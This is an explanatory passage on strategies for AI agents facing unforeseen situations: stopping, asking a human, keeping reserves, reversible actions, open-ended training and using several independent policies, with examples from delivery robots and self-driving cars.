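The simplest general response is to detect unfamiliar situations and stop. This suits the forager, who loses only a meal by leaving the mushroom. But detectors miss some unfamiliar inputs, and Lehman and colleagues note that recognising a new situation doesn't determine how to respond. Stopping can also be dangerous or disruptive on a road. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. Calling a person for help is often better if someone is available and there is time.

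An agent can keep its options open without recognising the situation it is in. An aircraft with spare fuel can cope with a closed runway, a storm or a reason for delay that no one has thought of. Similarly, the delivery robot could keep some battery in reserve and prefer routes on which it can turn back. The reserve leaves less battery for every normal trip, and its size is still a guess. It also protects only against running short of battery. Choosing reversible actions has a similar weakness, because the robot has to know which actions it can reverse. It would roll onto the ice if it wrongly expected to be able to roll off again.

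Open-ended training is meant to improve the agent itself. A program keeps generating new tasks, often harder or stranger ones as the agent improves, so the agent has to keep adapting. Lehman and colleagues consider this promising but know of no work that has used it to tackle unforeseen situations directly. Most open-ended training uses short tasks within one class of environments, so it may produce agents that adapt quickly within that class but are unprepared for anything outside it.

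A company can also avoid depending on a single policy. Lehman and colleagues warn that when hundreds of cars run the same software, one rare weather condition can make them all fail on the same day. Suppose two policies each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a new kind of storm. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. But testing two policies takes more work than testing one, and independence is hard to achieve. Policies trained on the same data may fail together, as the members of an ensemble can.
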